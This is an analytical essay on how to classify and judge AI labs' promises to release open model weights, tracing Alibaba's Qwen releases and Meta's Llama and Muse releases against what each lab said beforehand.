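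**What will the lab deliver, and under what licence?** If the lab says only "open-source", a reader can safely expect only the weights. If it names no licence, its earlier licences are only a rough guide. Alibaba, for example, used different licences for two models in the same month.

**When is the release due?** A date is easy to check. If a promise names only a unit of time, that unit sets a rough limit. "In the coming days" expires after about two weeks, and "in the coming weeks" after about two months. "Soon" is barely better than no date. It seems fair to give an undated promise six months, because models age quickly. Alibaba, for example, went from Qwen3.6 in April 2026 to Qwen4 in November. Six months is a judgement, and someone who wants a model for historical research could reasonably allow longer.

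A lab might attach conditions to its promise, such as "if the model passes our safety tests" or "once the next version is stable". These conditions are legitimate when the lab states them in advance. But if the lab alone decides whether a condition has been met, it has promised less than it seems to. A condition that the lab first mentions after the deadline wasn't part of the promise, though it may still be a good excuse.

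**Does the promise widen or narrow what the lab said before?** If a lab promises in January to release its flagship's weights and announces in June that it will release "smaller variants", releasing the variants keeps only the June promise. The lab still has to release the flagship's weights, because making a smaller promise doesn't cancel an earlier one. Anyone who reads only the June announcement will miss the January promise.

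### Four real statements

In *OpenAI Figures Out Their Path Back to "Open"* (August 2025), Siegler predicted that Meta would end up "locking down their flagship models while open-weighting subsets of those models". Siegler is a commentator and doesn't work for Meta, so the prediction didn't commit the company to anything.

Statements of intention can be very weak. Earlier in 2025, someone on Reddit asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing model weights. In a reply that the programmer Simon Willison recorded, Altman said the company was discussing it. He thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed "to figure out a different open source strategy". This was at most an intention to find a strategy, though people who wanted weights might have found it encouraging. Altman added that some colleagues disagreed and that it wasn't the highest priority.

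Alibaba made a specific promise and a general commitment in a single sentence in April 2026. At the end of the launch post for Alibaba Cloud's closed model *Qwen3.6-Plus*, the Qwen team wrote that "in the coming days, we will also open-source smaller-scale variants" and reaffirmed its "commitment to accessibility and community-driven innovation". A developer could check the promise within a couple of weeks, but probably nothing short of Alibaba closing all its models would show the commitment to be false.

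| | Siegler on Meta | Altman on OpenAI | Alibaba's promise | Alibaba's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Prediction | Statement of intention, at most | Specific promise | General commitment |
| Which model? | Subsets of the flagships | None | Smaller variants of Qwen3.6 | None |
| What, and what licence? | Weights, no licence given | Nothing definite | "Open-source", no licence given | Nothing definite |
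| By when? | No date | No date | "In the coming days" | No date |
| Conditions? | None | Agreement on a strategy | None | None |
| Wider or narrower? | Narrower than Meta's practice of opening its flagship | Wider than OpenAI's practice at the time | Narrower than Qwen3, when Alibaba opened every model it announced | Neither |

Other statements fall between a plan and a promise. In August 2026, Alibaba described the weights of Qwen3.8-Max as "scheduled for release next week". A schedule may be only a plan, and Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* reported that the company "planned" the release. But Alibaba's official announcement named one model and one week, with no disclaimer, so most developers would reasonably have taken it as a promise.

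The Qwen4 pledge is less clear because the available accounts differ in tone. Park used the Korean word 예정, which means planned or scheduled, while 钛媒体 used a plain "will" in Chinese. It still seems best to count it as a specific promise, since Alibaba identified a class of models and stated no reservations.

### Six possible outcomes

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The lab delivered everything it promised, in time and on the terms it stated. |
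| Kept in part | The deadline has passed, and the lab has delivered only some of the models, or has delivered them on narrower terms. |
| Late | The lab delivered everything, but after the deadline. |
| Broken | The deadline has passed and the lab has delivered nothing, or the lab has withdrawn the promise. |
| Pending | The deadline hasn't passed, and the lab still has something to deliver. |
| Untestable | The lab was so vague that no release, or failure to release, could settle the matter. |

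A broken promise becomes a late one if the lab eventually delivers. This can be harsh on a lab that is a day behind, so it helps to report the length of the delay with the outcome. General commitments are nearly always untestable. A wrong prediction is not a broken promise, and neither is a stated intention that the lab drops, if it tells people promptly.

Some invented cases show where these definitions need judgement.

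A lab with a two-trillion-parameter flagship promises "smaller variants" and releases two models that can barely write a paragraph. The models are smaller, but a promise is supposed to offer something the hearer wants, and the lab knew that developers expected models they could use. "Kept in part" seems the right verdict, though a generous one. Size alone doesn't decide the case, since a model with 0.6 billion parameters can be useful on a phone.

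Another lab promises to release its flagship's weights within six months and releases them three years after that deadline. The promise was broken during those three years and now counts as kept late. A historian of AI might still be delighted to have the weights. But calling the release "late" doesn't capture how little it is now worth to a company that wanted to build a product on the model and has long since chosen another one.

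A third lab releases all its models, including the flagship, but forbids commercial use. If it promised "the weights", it has kept its promise. If it promised to "open-source" them without naming a licence, a strict reader would say it has kept the promise only in part, because open source includes the freedom to use a model for any purpose. The strict reading is better here because, although labs have blurred whether "open source" covers training data and code, few developers would expect it to exclude businesses. The restriction might not affect a university researcher, but it would stop a startup from using the models in its business.

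Finally, suppose a lab promises to release a model after safety testing but never runs the tests. The lab was responsible for running them, so it can't use the unmet condition to keep the promise pending indefinitely. After six months, the promise is broken. If the lab had run the tests and the model had failed, the lab would not have had to release it.

### Has a lab kept its word if it delivers the smaller models?

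A lab that keeps its flagship closed and releases the smaller models it promised can defend itself with a short argument:

1. A lab owes the public a model's weights only if it has promised them.
2. This lab promised the smaller models of the generation and nothing else.
3. A lab keeps a promise by delivering what it promised, in time and on the terms it stated.
4. This lab has delivered the smaller models in that way.
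5. Therefore it has kept its word, and it breaks no commitment by withholding the flagship.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. A critic can check the fourth by looking at the files and their dates. The third is hard to dispute, though the toy models show that people can disagree about what a lab promised. The second takes more work to check, because the lab may have said something broader years earlier, or its chief executive may have in an interview.

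Most critics would probably argue that a lab can't suddenly stop releasing weights if people have reasonably relied on it to continue, even if it never used the word "promise". For example, a lab may have published its best model's weights year after year, while developers wrote software for its architecture and companies bought servers to run the next version. The lab knows this and has benefited from it. As an example of how widely a lab's models can be used, Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models and over 300,000 models that other people have derived from them, according to eWeek.

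The critic is right that people can wrong others by misleading them without making a promise. Scanlon has a separate rule for this, Principle M (reproduced in Lee 2010, *Scanlon's Principle M*). It forbids getting someone to do something by leading them to expect something in return that you don't intend to give, when you can foresee that they will suffer a significant loss. A lab would violate it if it secretly decided to keep its flagship's weights closed and then let volunteers spend months preparing software for those weights.

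The lab can reply that a practice of releasing weights isn't a promise to continue. When it released its last flagship, it said nothing about the next one. Principle F doesn't obviously apply, because it covers people who set out to assure others about what they will do, and a lab can publish weights without trying to do that. Also, if every release obliged a lab to release its next model, a cautious lab might never publish its first.

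The reply is mostly right, but the lab still has some responsibility. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that only Scanlon's Principle F requires people who have created expectations to do what others expect. His other principles let them warn those who hold the expectations or compensate them for their losses instead. So a lab with a long habit of openness may owe its users a clear, early warning that the next flagship will stay closed, even though it doesn't owe them the weights. If it says nothing until launch day, people who bought servers in the meantime can fairly complain about the silence, which the lab could easily have avoided.

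The complaint is stronger the more reasonable it was to rely on the practice. It is weak for Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba had opened only one Max model before it, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that the top-tier Qwen models since late 2025 had been closed. A company that bought servers for Qwen4-Max because Qwen3.8-Max was open was taking a gamble. Still, Alibaba could have said plainly that it would keep the weights, instead of leaving people to notice that the launch post didn't mention them.

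Past practice is better evidence of what a lab means when it does make a promise. Alibaba has released small and medium models in many sizes, including all eight Qwen3 models on a single day. A developer who read in November that smaller Qwen4 models were coming could reasonably expect several usable sizes, even though Alibaba hadn't listed any. If the company released only one, it would be hard to argue that developers should have expected no more.

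## Alibaba's promises and releases from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8

Alibaba has a good record of releasing the small models it promises and a much weaker one with flagships. Between February 2025 and August 2026, the Qwen team usually released promised small models within three weeks. It twice promised the weights of its strongest models. The first time, it named two models and released neither. The second time, it released a version that can't read images.

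The table covers general-purpose language models. The strongest hosted model is the best one Alibaba put on its API before the next generation arrived.

| Generation | Strongest hosted model | Largest open-weight model | What Alibaba promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Max | 72B | Weights of Qwen2.5-Max and QwQ-Max "soon" | Broken |
| | | | "A series" of smaller QwQ models | Kept in part |
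| Qwen3 | Qwen3-Max | 235B-A22B | Nothing specific | None to judge |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus, a hosted version of the open 397B model | 397B-A17B | "More sizes" | Kept, in 14 days |
| Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35B-A3B | "Smaller-scale variants" "in the coming days" | Late, by about six days |
| Qwen3.7 | Qwen3.7-Max | None | Nothing | None to judge |
| Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4T-A95B | Weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following week | Kept in part |
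| | | | Weights of a 27B model | Kept |

### The flagships promised in February 2025

Alibaba has sold closed models alongside open ones for years. *More, Better Open Source Options* reported that Alibaba launched Qwen2.5 with downloadable models of up to 72 billion parameters and two others, Qwen Plus and Qwen Turbo, that were available only through its API. Alibaba added the API-only Max line in January 2025.

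In February 2025, Qwen previewed QwQ-Max, a version of Qwen2.5-Max that reasons at length before it answers. The team said it would open-source both models under Apache 2.0 and described the launch as "planned soon". It said it would also release "a series of smaller QwQ variants, such as QwQ-32B", which people could run on their own devices.

QwQ-Max-Preview wrote this announcement itself, and the team published the model's working next to the finished text. It may seem odd to hold a company to a sentence that its model composed. But the working shows that the model had instructions to mention the Apache 2.0 release, and the team put the result on its own blog. The Korea Times (2025) duly reported that the Qwen team had said it would open-source QwQ-Max and the base version of Qwen2.5-Max. (A base version is a model before the training that teaches it to follow instructions.)

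It seems fair to count the post as a promise, because it named two models and a licence and contained no reservations, although "planned" is weaker than "will".

Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March under Apache 2.0, as Willison recorded in *QwQ-32B*. Compressed versions took up as little as 17.2 gigabytes, so the model was small enough to run on people's own machines. It seems to have been the only model in the promised "series", so strictly the team only partly kept this part of the promise. Few developers probably minded, because Alibaba released eight open Qwen3 models in April.

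Alibaba did not openly release either of the big models, Qwen2.5-Max or QwQ-Max. The best evidence is the Qwen3.8 model card from August 2026, in which Qwen wrote that it was bringing a Max-class model to open release "for the first time". Both earlier models were Max-class. Eighteen months is too long to count as "soon" for models that Alibaba had replaced several times by then. Under the six-month limit for undated promises, this one expired in August 2025.

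The February post is better treated as separate promises. Calling it a single promise "kept in part" because QwQ-32B was released would let a lab make up for a missing flagship with a small model it had promised separately. A university that wanted to study Qwen2.5-Max got nothing it could use for that purpose.

People seem to have forgotten this promise, and sometimes the model too. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*, written shortly before the August 2026 release, lists four earlier Max models, starting with Qwen3-Max-Preview in September 2025. It omits Qwen2.5-Max, the Max model whose weights Alibaba had promised to publish.

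### When Alibaba's best models were open

For several months in 2025, anyone could download the most capable Qwen3 model, the largest of the eight released in April. Alibaba later published the weights of an improved reasoning version, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which appears in Product Hunt's *Binyuan Hui*.

In July 2025, Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said the Qwen family had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", meaning that Alibaba had opened models of every size and for every kind of data, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). That description was generous even then, because Qwen2.5-Max was still closed. It also covered only what Alibaba had already done, so it didn't commit the company to anything.

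In September, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model, and did not release its weights. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* described it as Alibaba's biggest language model to date. The company paired it with an open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which handles images as well as text. The arrangement for Qwen4 is much the same, except that its open model has 35 billion parameters instead of 235 billion.

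With Qwen3.5, Alibaba went back to opening its best model of the generation, releasing a model with 397 billion parameters on 16 February 2026. Qwen wrote in the release log on the code-sharing site GitHub, "More sizes are coming & Happy Chinese New Year!" The promise gave no sizes or dates, but Qwen kept it, releasing three more models on 24 February and another four on 2 March, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters.

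Alibaba also sold a hosted model called Qwen3.5-Plus, which confused people. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, quotes Lin Junyang, the technical lead of the Qwen team, as saying that Plus was the open 397B model running on Alibaba's servers. The hosted version could read a million tokens instead of 256,000 and came with web search and a tool for running code. Both versions accepted images. So people who downloaded the weights got essentially the model Alibaba was selling, without some features that they could partly build themselves.

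### Lin Junyang's departure and Eddie Wu's memo

News of Lin's resignation broke two days after the last Qwen3.5 models came out. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, approved the resignation on 5 March 2026. Several core team members also left, including Yu Bowen, who led post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant.

A reorganisation was a major reason for the departures. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to split the Qwen team into several independent units, which greatly reduced the number of people Lin managed. Executives admitted at an internal meeting that they hadn't communicated the changes well enough. The company was also trying to work out how open releases affected its API sales.

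According to CnTechPost, Wu addressed the worry about openness in a memo to staff the same day, saying Alibaba would adhere to its open-source strategy. In the memo, Wu also called large foundation models a critical strategy and promised more money for research and recruitment. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, took temporary charge of Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba unit that develops Qwen. Alibaba had also hired Zhou Hao, a former senior researcher at Google, to lead work including Qwen's post-training.

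Wu wrote the memo to employees, who wanted to know whether their work would change, and named no model, size or date. An "open-source strategy" could mean opening every model, or opening small ones to attract customers for the closed flagship. Developers could reasonably find the memo encouraging, but it is hard to say what would have broken the commitment.

The memo left Alibaba room to keep some models closed. Four weeks later, the company had released three closed models in three days, as Jordamøn (2026) noted. They were an upgraded image generator, Qwen3.6-Plus, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media. Two weeks after that, Alibaba published a new open model.

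The dates don't fit a simple story in which Lin kept Qwen open and the successors closed it. Alibaba had closed Qwen3-Max six months before Lin left, and it opened Qwen3.8-Max five months after. The change of leadership may still have mattered, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* pointed out that the closures followed it.

### Qwen3.6 and the "coming days"

The Qwen team announced Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April as a hosted model. The same model was not available on Hugging Face under another name, although Lin's explanation of Qwen3.5-Plus might have led people to expect it. In the launch post, Alibaba Cloud promised only "smaller-scale variants", to follow "in the coming days".

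Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April. The first came on the last day of the two weeks that the promise's wording allowed. Because the promise said "variants", it required a second model, which came about six days late.

Taken literally, the promise was kept late, but the lapse was minor. A reader who counts 20 days as "the coming days" could say Alibaba kept it on time, and the delay probably disrupted no one's plans. The releases were also substantial. On a test of command-line work, Alibaba Cloud reported a score of 51.5 for the new 35B model, against 40.5 for the Qwen3.5 model of the same size.

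Developers got eight open models in the Qwen3.5 generation, the largest with 397 billion parameters, but only two in Qwen3.6, the larger less than a tenth of that size. On 20 April, between the releases of the two open Qwen3.6 models, Alibaba released a stronger closed model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. None of this broke Alibaba's promise, which did not specify model sizes.

When the 35B model came out, Alibaba Cloud wrote that the open Qwen3.6 family "keeps expanding" and told readers to "stay tuned for our future releases". After that, the GitHub log lists only the 27B model. No open Qwen3.6 model with 100 or 400 billion parameters had come out by the end of May, but Alibaba had never mentioned one.

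### No open weights for Qwen3.7

Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May 2026 and kept it closed. It did the same with the cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus, which Feedbagel's *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus combines visual AI with autonomous agent capabilities for coding* lists as a proprietary model without open weights.

Alibaba appears not to have released a smaller Qwen3.7 model for download. The GitHub log goes straight from Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April to Qwen3.8 on 12 August. On 28 July, Qwen's Hugging Face page had collections of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models but none for Qwen3.7. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, told its customers that the open line had "skipped 3.7 entirely" and that Alibaba had never announced a plan to open Qwen3.7-Max. These sources agree, though the log could be incomplete and Yotta Labs could be wrong.

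In the one generation for which Alibaba released no weights, it broke no promise because it hadn't made one. Counting kept and broken promises is a poor way to measure how open a lab is, because a lab that promised nothing and released nothing would have no broken promises.

### When the Qwen3.8-Max weights came out

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Three days earlier, its Chinese rival Moonshot had released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Alibaba promised open weights "soon" but gave no date or licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it’s second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026).

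Alibaba was more precise in its official launch announcement on Monday 3 August, which scheduled the weights for "next week" (10 to 16 August). The Qwen team's own launch post said more firmly that the weights "will be open-sourced".

The weights came out on Wednesday 12 August, the date in Qwen's GitHub log. On the same day, vLLM (2026) announced that its widely used software could run the model. Some reports give 13 August because of the time difference. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) went online at 00:22 on the 13th, Beijing time, when it was still the afternoon of the 12th in London. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the launch to 2 August and puts the release of the weights within a week of it, but they came out ten days after that date.

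Alibaba had also announced a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to go with the large one. It published the smaller model on Friday 14 August, in the same week, keeping to the timing it had announced.

### The licence

The small model came under Apache 2.0, and the large one under a new Qwen3.8-Max licence. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares the new licence to the short, permissive MIT licence with some conditions added. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. The licence also sets a $50 million revenue threshold for companies that sell the model as a service. This threshold doesn't apply to purely internal use, as eWeek noted, or to some single-purpose tools.

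Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) called this "a calculated exercise in platform capture" and said Alibaba was abandoning the Apache 2.0 licence of earlier models. The criticism has some merit, because the threshold applies to the companies most likely to compete with Alibaba's own cloud. But Alibaba had used other licences before. Qwen2.5's 3B and 72B models required special arrangements for commercial use, so the 72B model, the largest open model of that generation, was arguably more restricted than Qwen3.8-Max.

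Alibaba hadn't named a licence in August. The new licence satisfies a promise to release "model weights", but the revenue threshold is harder to reconcile with the promise to "open-source" them.

### What was missing from the weights

Alibaba named the downloadable files Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B rather than Qwen3.8-Max. In the model card, Qwen described Qwen3.8-Max as "the official version" based on those files, "with more features".

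| | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images and video | Text only |
| Thinking before an answer | Users can switch it off | Always on, at three levels of effort |
| Context length | 1 million tokens by default | 262,144 tokens, extensible to about 1 million |
| Built-in tools | Yes | No |

Some of these differences don't matter for the promise. Tools such as web search are separate programs that Alibaba runs around the model, so nobody would expect a file of weights to include them. The shorter context is mostly a matter of settings. According to the model card, users can extend it to a million tokens, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the million-token context as missing from the download.

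Vision is different, because a model needs trained weights to process images. If the hospital from the earlier example had bought servers to summarise scanned letters with Qwen3.8-Max, the download would have been no use. Oddly, the hospital could have used Qwen3.8-27B, which has about a ninetieth of the parameters but reads images and lets users switch thinking off. Alibaba withheld both abilities from the Qwen3.8-Max download.

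Users also can't turn off thinking, though this is a smaller loss. The model writes out its reasoning before every answer, even when asked only whether an email is a complaint. Users can set the effort to low, but a host handling millions of short requests would still pay for many unwanted tokens.

Alibaba has a reasonable defence. It promised to release the weights, and it released all 2.4 trillion on time and free of charge to nearly everyone. It stated the limits in the model card, so it didn't mislead anyone who read the card before downloading. Qwen3.8-Max was impressive mostly for its coding and office work, most of which involves text. Alibaba never explicitly said in the announcement that the downloadable version would accept images.

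But Alibaba described Qwen3.8-Max in the announcement as "a multimodal foundation" that "natively supports visual intelligence", and said in the next paragraph that the weights would follow. A reader would naturally expect the weights of the model just described. Qwen3.5 encouraged the same expectation, since the open version of that flagship accepted images. Alibaba had also trained Qwen3.8-Max on text and images together from the start, so vision was not a late addition that the company might have thought of as a separate product.

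The promise therefore counts as "kept in part", and would even if Alibaba had used the Apache 2.0 license. It would have counted as "kept" if Alibaba had added the words "text-only" to the announcement on 3 August. Even without the missing parts, researchers and companies got the main part of one of the strongest models in the world, far more than Alibaba had released from any earlier Max model.

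The downloadable weights of Qwen3.8-Max were also soon older than the model Alibaba was selling. Alibaba gave an upgraded version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, further training in coding and office work. TechNode reported that this version was available through Alibaba's services and API. This doesn't affect the verdict, because Alibaba hadn't promised the weights of later versions.

### Did Qwen4-Max break with earlier flagships?

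When Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, Stan wrote that this was "unlike earlier Qwen flagships". *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* contrasted Qwen4-Max only with Qwen3.8-Max. According to the Qwen3.8 model card, no Max model before Qwen3.8-Max was open. These accounts can all be right, because people use "flagship" for different things.

| Meaning of "flagship" | Earlier flagships with open weights | Is Qwen4-Max a break? |
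|---|---|---|
| A model in the Max line | Qwen3.8-Max, without vision | Only with that one model |
| The most capable model of its generation | Qwen3 until September 2025, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 | Yes with these, no with Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 |
| The largest model a lab has opened | All of them, by definition | The question doesn't arise |

A single publisher can switch between these meanings. DeepLearning.AI, which offers an AI newsletter and courses, described the open Qwen3.5 family as "Alibaba's latest flagship models" in *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. A few months later, in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, it wrote that top-tier Qwen models had been closed since late 2025. The two statements are consistent if "top-tier" refers to the Max line and "flagship" to the best of the new generation.

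The most useful meaning of "flagship" here is the most capable model of a generation, because that is the model people go without when a lab withholds it. By that meaning, Stan's plural is defensible, though it is too generous for the Max line alone. But "break" is misleading, because Alibaba had no settled habit of opening its best model. It opened the best Qwen3 model and then kept a better one closed, opened Qwen3.5, kept Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 closed, and opened most of Qwen3.8. Someone predicting in October whether Alibaba would release the weights of its next flagship could have done little better than chance.

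The small models were much easier to predict. Alibaba had opened some in every generation except Qwen3.7, and whenever it promised them, at least one arrived within three weeks. Qwen4-35B-A3B fits this pattern, arriving 18 days after the November promise. How many models to expect is less certain. Seven more followed Qwen3.5's first release, but there were only two Qwen3.6 models and apparently one small QwQ.

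### Image and video models

Alibaba's image and video models also became less open, though there is less evidence for this. Alibaba openly released the original Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter model that generates images and the text inside them. By April 2026, Jordamøn had found newer models from the Qwen image family and from Wan, Alibaba's family of video generators, on the commercial platform Civitai but not on Hugging Face. The image generator Alibaba launched around the start of that month was available only through its API.

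The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* also described a change of course at Alibaba, and gave the closed Qwen3.5-Omni as another example. So Ye's claim that Alibaba had opened models for every kind of data was out of date within nine months. Someone who wanted to make videos on their own computer could keep using an older Wan model, but would fall further behind paying customers with each release.

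The shift wasn't complete. In July 2026, Qwen's Hugging Face page still offered collections of open Qwen3 models for recognising speech, producing speech and interpreting images. The 27B model that Alibaba opened in August could also interpret images and video. The models Alibaba had stopped releasing openly were mainly its newest ones for generating pictures and video.

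## Meta's promises and releases from Llama to Muse

Unlike Alibaba, Meta once made a habit of openly releasing its best model. In July 2024 it let anyone download its largest language model. By October 2026 it was selling its best model through an API, and its strongest open model was two releases behind.

Meta mostly made this change without breaking promises, because it had promised very little. The exception is Llama 4 Behemoth, a flagship that Meta previewed but never released, though it had only implied that it would. Meta kept the promises it made in 2026, two of them about a week late.

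| When | What Meta or Zuckerberg said | Kind of statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta is "committed to open source AI" | General commitment | Untestable |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth is still in training | Implied promise of its weights | Broken |
| July 2025 | Meta must be careful about what it opens | Warning | None to judge |
| April 2026 | Meta hopes to open future versions of Muse Spark | Statement of intention | None to judge |
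| April 2026 | The Muse family will include new open-source models | Specific promise, no date | Late, by a week |
| August 2026 | Meta will release "some open source models soon" | Specific promise, though a vague one | Kept |
| August 2026 | The weights of Muse Spark 1.2 will follow within weeks | Specific promise | Late, by about five days |

### The 2024 letter

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Its licence let almost anyone use the model commercially, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for permission. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open models to overtake closed ones, as the open operating system Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that companies sold.

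Zuckerberg told developers that with Llama they could keep their data private, fine-tune the model, and avoid depending on a supplier that might change the model or stop serving them. He said openness suited Meta because the company didn't want to get locked into a competitor's technology, and because it didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it wouldn't lose revenue by giving them away.

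In the letter, Zuckerberg predicted, but did not promise, that future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry, starting in 2025. The prediction turned out badly. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg came closest to a promise when he said that Meta was committed to open-source AI, but he named no future model or date, so Meta could have released one small model a year and still claimed to be honouring that commitment.

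He had also been more guarded in an April 2024 interview, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta developed, and that Meta would keep a model closed if its abilities made a release irresponsible. Anyone who knew about the interview had reason not to read the letter as a promise to open every flagship.

A critic could reply that the letter did more than describe Meta's plans. Zuckerberg wrote it to persuade developers to build on Llama, and he told them Llama would be around for the long term. Scanlon's Principle F requires deliberately assuring people, and the letter comes much closer to that than Alibaba's opening of one Max model does. Many developers did build on Llama, and *Life After Llama* noted that Meta's later move to a closed model worried them.

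The critic has a point, but these developers lost less than it might seem. Zuckerberg's main assurance was that nobody could take Llama away from them, and nobody has. They did lose a successor they had reasonably expected, and Meta owed them a clear warning about that, but not its weights.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It also previewed Behemoth, which had almost two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta called Behemoth its most powerful model but said it was still in training, and gave no release date. Meta had already used Behemoth to train the smaller models by distillation, but developers could download only Scout and Maverick.

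Meta never released Behemoth, the teacher model. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back after poor results in internal tests, and that staff had discussed developing a closed model instead.

Behemoth had apparently not been released by August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) dates Meta's previous open model to more than a year earlier, so Behemoth could not have come out in between. Meta's developer website lists nothing newer than Llama 4 under the Llama name. 0dev's *Meta Open-Sources Muse Spark 1.2 Amid Llama 4 Behemoth Release Delays* still described the model as delayed, but the article is weak evidence because it wrongly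 says Meta had already open-sourced Muse Spark 1.2.

Whether Meta broke a promise here is debatable. It never committed to publishing Behemoth's weights, and a company can show people a model without offering it to them. But Meta presented Behemoth as part of a family of open models, and its only stated reason for withholding the weights was that training hadn't finished. A reasonable developer would have expected the weights once training was done. It seems fair to call this an implied promise, which expired after six months, in October 2025.

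Researchers might have wanted to study or distil the model even if it was disappointing. Most developers would probably have ignored it, and Meta might say that it did everyone a favour by not releasing it. Even if Meta never implied a promise to release the model, it should have told developers promptly when it gave up on the release, and it doesn't seem to have done so.

### The 2025 memo

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published the memo *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits of very capable AI as widely as possible but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because such systems would raise new safety concerns.

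He gave investors another reason on an earnings call the same day. He said some models were becoming too big for most people to use, and he wondered whether releasing them would mainly help Meta's competitors. He added that Meta had never opened everything and that he expected it to keep sharing leading open models.

The memo gave a vague warning eight months before Meta launched a closed flagship. A lab that is careful about what it opens might still release every model after testing it thoroughly. The remark about competitors on the earnings call would have been more useful to a developer deciding whether to wait for the next Llama, because it suggested that Meta might keep a large model closed even if it was safe.

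### A closed model and two statements about the future

Meta's next flagship, launched on 8 April 2026, was Muse Spark rather than a Llama model. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit Meta had set up the previous summer. The launch followed a reorganisation in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer.

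People could use Muse Spark on Meta's website and in its app, and a few selected customers got API access. The Decoder article *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. That is slightly inaccurate because Behemoth's weights weren't open either, but Meta had never finished Behemoth or launched it as a product.

Meta hoped to release future versions under an open-source licence, according to The Next Web (2026). Zuckerberg was firmer in a post on Threads, where he said the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

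Zuckerberg's post identified a class of models and stated no conditions, so it counts as a promise. Because it referred to models in the plural, Meta had to release at least two, and the deadline for an undated promise is six months. Meta released one in August and the second on 15 October, a week late. The deadline is only a rough one, so this is little reason to think worse of Meta.

One of the reasons in the 2024 letter had weakened by July 2026, because Meta was selling API access to an upgraded version, Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg calling other labs' pricing "very extreme". Meta could afford to charge less because it still made its money from advertising. But it now had some revenue to lose if it published the weights and let other companies sell the same model.

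### Muse Glimmer and the August pledges

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Meta compressed it to cut its memory use from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it could run on one consumer graphics card. Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models. Meta reported that it beat two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

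Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies of any size could build on it. If Meta had stopped there, its position would have resembled Alibaba's in December, with a closed flagship and a small open model that fits on a good home computer.

But Meta also made a bigger promise, to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Other accounts were less specific. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that Meta planned to release weights for "a version of" Muse Spark in the coming weeks, and Chan wrote only that Meta would give developers a way to access Muse Spark 1.2.

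Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 only five days earlier, on 5 August, as an API-only model costing $1.25 per million input tokens, according to Enterprise DNA. So Meta was promising the weights of what was then its strongest model, but it specified the model by version number and never promised to open whichever model was best.

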